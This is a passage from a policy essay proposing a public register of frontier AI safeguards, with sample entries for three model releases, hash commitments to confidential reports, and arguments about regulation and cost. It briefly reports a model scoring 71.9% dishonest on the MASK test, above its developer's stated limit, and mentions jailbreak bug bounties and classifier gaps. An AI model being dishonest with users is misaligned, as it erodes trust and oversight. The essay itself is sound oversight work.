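The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard follows releases. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what companies and their leaders have said with what they have done. Its entries include political statements as well as promises. One contrasts Dario Amodei's warnings about AI with lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. That may be an inconsistency, but it isn't a missing safeguard. Both trackers are useful for finding problems, but neither can be used to calculate the rate of broken promises.

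The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers companies' good and bad practices and summarises them in grades. Axios reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Grades let readers compare companies quickly, but they can't show whether a particular classifier was running on a particular day.

Anthropic's roadmap log is the closest existing example of such a record, because it gives the date and reason for each change, even the correction of a mistyped deadline. But Anthropic judges its own results, and the log does not cover the conditions of release.

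Among published proposals, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) comes closest to separating the two kinds of safeguard. Ayobami wants regulators to require one report before deployment and another afterwards. The first would describe the mitigations and give evidence that they work. The second would cover how well they have held up and what misuse the company has detected. Standard templates would make the reports comparable, and government-accredited auditors would check them.

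### A register in eight fields

The register below is a synthesis made for this reference. Most of its parts come from the records above and are applied here to individual safeguards. The new parts are the two tests of kind, the record of how a safeguard was working on release day, and the combination of all eight fields.

| Field | What it contains | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The promise word for word, with the document, version and date | METR's comparison |
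| Kind | Would release have waited? Does it limit users? | The separate appendices of the Vogtle licence |
| Trigger | The ability, event or date that makes the safeguard due | The milestones in the Vogtle licence |
| Dates | The first promised date and every revision, with reasons | FDA's original schedules; Anthropic's log |
| Evidence and tester | Each test, its pass mark, its result and who ran it | Vogtle's acceptance criteria |
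| State on release day | Working, partly working or off, with the version and starting time | The NRC's finding and programme table |
| Approver | The person or body that decided, and when | Bowman's letter |
| Rule for change | What would loosen, tighten or end the measure, and each change so far | The start-up steps at Vogtle; FDA's "released" status |

Each entry should cover one version of a model, because a product can keep its name when the model behind it changes. Such an entry would have shown which model Google's updated Deep Think mode was running on, or that Google had not said.

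The company would fill in the entry, but somebody else should hold the register and timestamp each submission on receipt. A regulator could do this, or an independent body if no regulator will. Old versions of an entry would stay public. The company should also explain why any field is empty, since "withheld for security", "not tested" and "no such rule" mean very different things.

The "kind" field needs the most judgement. A company could claim that every safeguard was a condition of release, and an outsider can rarely prove otherwise. The claim is more useful if the company has to make it before launch. If a company lists a classifier as a release condition in August and launches without it in September, the entry is evidence of a breach.

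### Three entries from real releases

The table fills in the register for three measures. A dash means none of the public documents discussed here contains the information.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra: limits on advanced cyber work | Claude Fable 5: weapons classifiers | Grok Code Fast 1: limit on dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 September 2026 | 9 June 2026 | August 2025 |
| Exact text | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk (Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025) | "safeguards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (roadmap, section dated 22 February 2026) | Dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test (framework of 20 August 2025) |
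| Would release have waited? | Probably | Probably | Yes, by the text |
| Does it limit users? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trigger | Critical rating in cybersecurity | Ability to help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Deployment; xAI says coding models are exempt |
| Dates | No date promised | No date promised | No date promised |
| Evidence and tester | OpenAI: the public version completed 2.4% of exploit requests, the version for vetted defenders 92%; no pass mark | Outside bug bounty on the model's safeguards: no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours; no pass mark | 71.9% on MASK, against a limit of 50% |
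| State on release day | In place, by OpenAI's account; no public log | In place, by Anthropic's account; no public log | Limit exceeded |
| Approver | OpenAI's leadership, no name | — | — |
| Rule for change | "The right calibration", with no number or date | —; Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks on 7 August | No exception for coding models in the passage that sets the limit |

The Astra entry is reasonably full up to release day but has almost nothing after it. OpenAI published a measurement of how much ability the limits withhold, but a reader in December still can't tell what would justify giving that ability to more people. If OpenAI had put even a rough rule in the last field, such as a named test and a body to judge the results, outsiders could check each expansion of access against that rule.

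The promise for Fable 5 includes a standard of comparison, so the natural evidence would be results from running the same attacks against both the old and the new classifiers. The bug bounty measured how hard the new safeguards were to break, which is slightly different from how they compare with the old ones.

The Grok entry has the clearest text and, if the limit applied, the clearest breach. With a register, xAI would have had to either write its exemption for coding models into the trigger field before launch, where critics could have challenged it, or launch with a visible contradiction between two fields. OpenAI would also have had to publish its argument that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment before launch.

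No entry names an individual approver. Companies might object to naming one person, who could be harassed, but naming a committee or office would be enough. Even that would be an improvement at Google DeepMind, where the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body can stop a deployment independently of the company's executives.

### Committing to a confidential report with a hash

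Some of the evidence behind an entry has to stay secret, such as the exact attacks that a classifier missed. A company can still commit publicly to a confidential report by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

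The procedure has five steps:

1. The company finishes the report and saves the exact file.
2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. It computes the hash of the number and the file together.
4. It submits the hash to the register on or before release day, and the register records the time.
5. Months later, it gives an auditor the file and the number. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the public one.

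If the two strings match, the auditor can be confident that the company has not altered the report since release. To cheat, the company would need two different reports with the same hash, and finding such a pair by brute force would mean trying about 2^128 files. A machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need roughly ten trillion years. If researchers found a weakness in one hash function, commitments that relied on it alone could no longer be trusted, so it would be safer for the register to store hashes from two unrelated functions.

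The random number prevents anyone from guessing a log entry from its hash. An entry might contain only a classifier's name and the word "on" or "off", so without the random number, anyone could hash both versions and see which one matched.

A matching hash shows that a report hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the report was true. Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. If it had published the hash of a report describing them as fully working, the hash would still have matched. The method therefore helps most when somebody suspects that a company has altered its account after an incident.

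A company could also write one flattering report and one frank one, publish the hashes of both, and later disclose only the one that suited it. The register can prevent this by accepting only one hash per numbered report and listing each refusal to disclose a report. An auditor would still need logs, interviews or tests of the live product to check whether the reports were accurate.

The public version of Anthropic's roadmap has redactions, while all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text. An easy first step would be to publish a hash of the complete text with every update, so that an outside reviewer could later confirm that the goals they were shown matched those staff received at the time.

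Anthropic has also built a prototype for inference verification, which could help with the harder problem of checking that a public record is true. It checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began to attach digital signatures to all the text that its models process internally, and this caught one rare and harmless error. A similar system might one day confirm which version of a classifier had checked a given answer, though the prototype that Anthropic describes covers only the model.

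### Would a register help attackers?

Attackers could use a detailed register to learn which fields a classifier covers, how it fails and when it is down. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap. Nuclear regulators have the same problem and solve it by disclosing that a document exists but withholding its contents. The public index in the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* lists the security plan as part 8 of the application and marks it as withheld.

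An AI entry could do the same for attack results, detection thresholds and the details of monitoring. Publishing a safeguard's name, start date and approver would rarely help anyone break it. Live outages are harder to handle, because changing an entry to "off" would invite attacks. The company could tell the regulator at once and update the public entry after the repair, as long as the entry then showed when the outage began. The public would be uninformed until then, but publishing sooner would make the outage more dangerous.

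### Would companies simply promise less?

A register would give companies a reason to make vague promises, because any precise promise could become a documented failure. If critics are right about Anthropic's separate compliance document for California's law, this has already happened to some extent without a register. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

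A register would make vague commitments easier to spot. A company that promised only to reduce risk "appropriately" would leave the fields for the trigger, the pass mark and the rule for change blank, and readers could compare its entry with a competitor's. The blanks might embarrass a company that markets its models as trustworthy. But embarrassment probably wouldn't be enough, since leading companies have publicly weakened their commitments to pause.

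The FDA and the NRC avoid this problem because drug companies and reactor operators don't decide their obligations alone. Ayobami proposes similar rules for AI, with fixed risk levels and required actions at each. If a model reached the third of four levels, its developer would have to reduce the risk to a medium level or not deploy the model. Gallagher prefers the arrangement in financial accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She points to a related idea by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to reach them.

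The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against fixing standards in law now, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which are best. Gallagher partly agrees but doesn't think companies should write the rules instead. A register could start before the two sides settle the argument, because a law could require companies to fill in all eight fields without dictating what they promise. Companies could then no longer leave out the awkward fields, though they could still make weak promises.

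### Cost and rigidity

Most of the writing would take little effort, because a register entry would mainly collect facts from the system cards, internal safeguard reports and risk assessments that companies already produce. The number of entries also looks manageable. The FDA follows more than 2,000 open studies by 402 applicants, while a handful of frontier developers might have a few dozen safeguards each. Each new version would add entries, but most could point to the previous entry and record only what had changed.

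Independent checking would cost far more, and the nuclear example shows the burden can become a political issue. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting much of its licensing system. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that the changes could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. That figure covers the entire package, from emergency planning to licence renewals, so it doesn't measure the cost of keeping a list of tests. But the proposal suggests that detailed requirements can accumulate until the regulator wants to remove them.

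In October the NRC finalised a rule that saves effort by letting applicants reuse analyses and test data from government reactor demonstrations, though the agency still evaluates each commercial project independently (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). An AI register could likewise accept a government institute's jailbreak test as evidence if the institute tested the version that the company released.

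A register can record changes without forbidding them. Forbidding them would be a serious fault in AI, where a new jailbreak may require a new classifier within hours. FDA replaced 19 requirements with revised ones in fiscal 2024, and the old ones did not count as fulfilled. The Vogtle licence let the operator make certain changes to its test programme and report them within 30 days. It also let the operator begin some construction changes while the NRC considered the formal request, provided the operator would reverse them if the NRC refused.

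How much notice a change to an AI safeguard needs should depend on whether it tightens or loosens the safeguard. A company that tightens a filter during an attack could act first and update its entry in the public record within a few days. Loosening a filter can usually wait, so the company could publish the new text, the reason and the test results before the change takes effect. When a change does both, such as a new classifier that blocks more attacks in one field and fewer in another, the company would have to report each effect separately.
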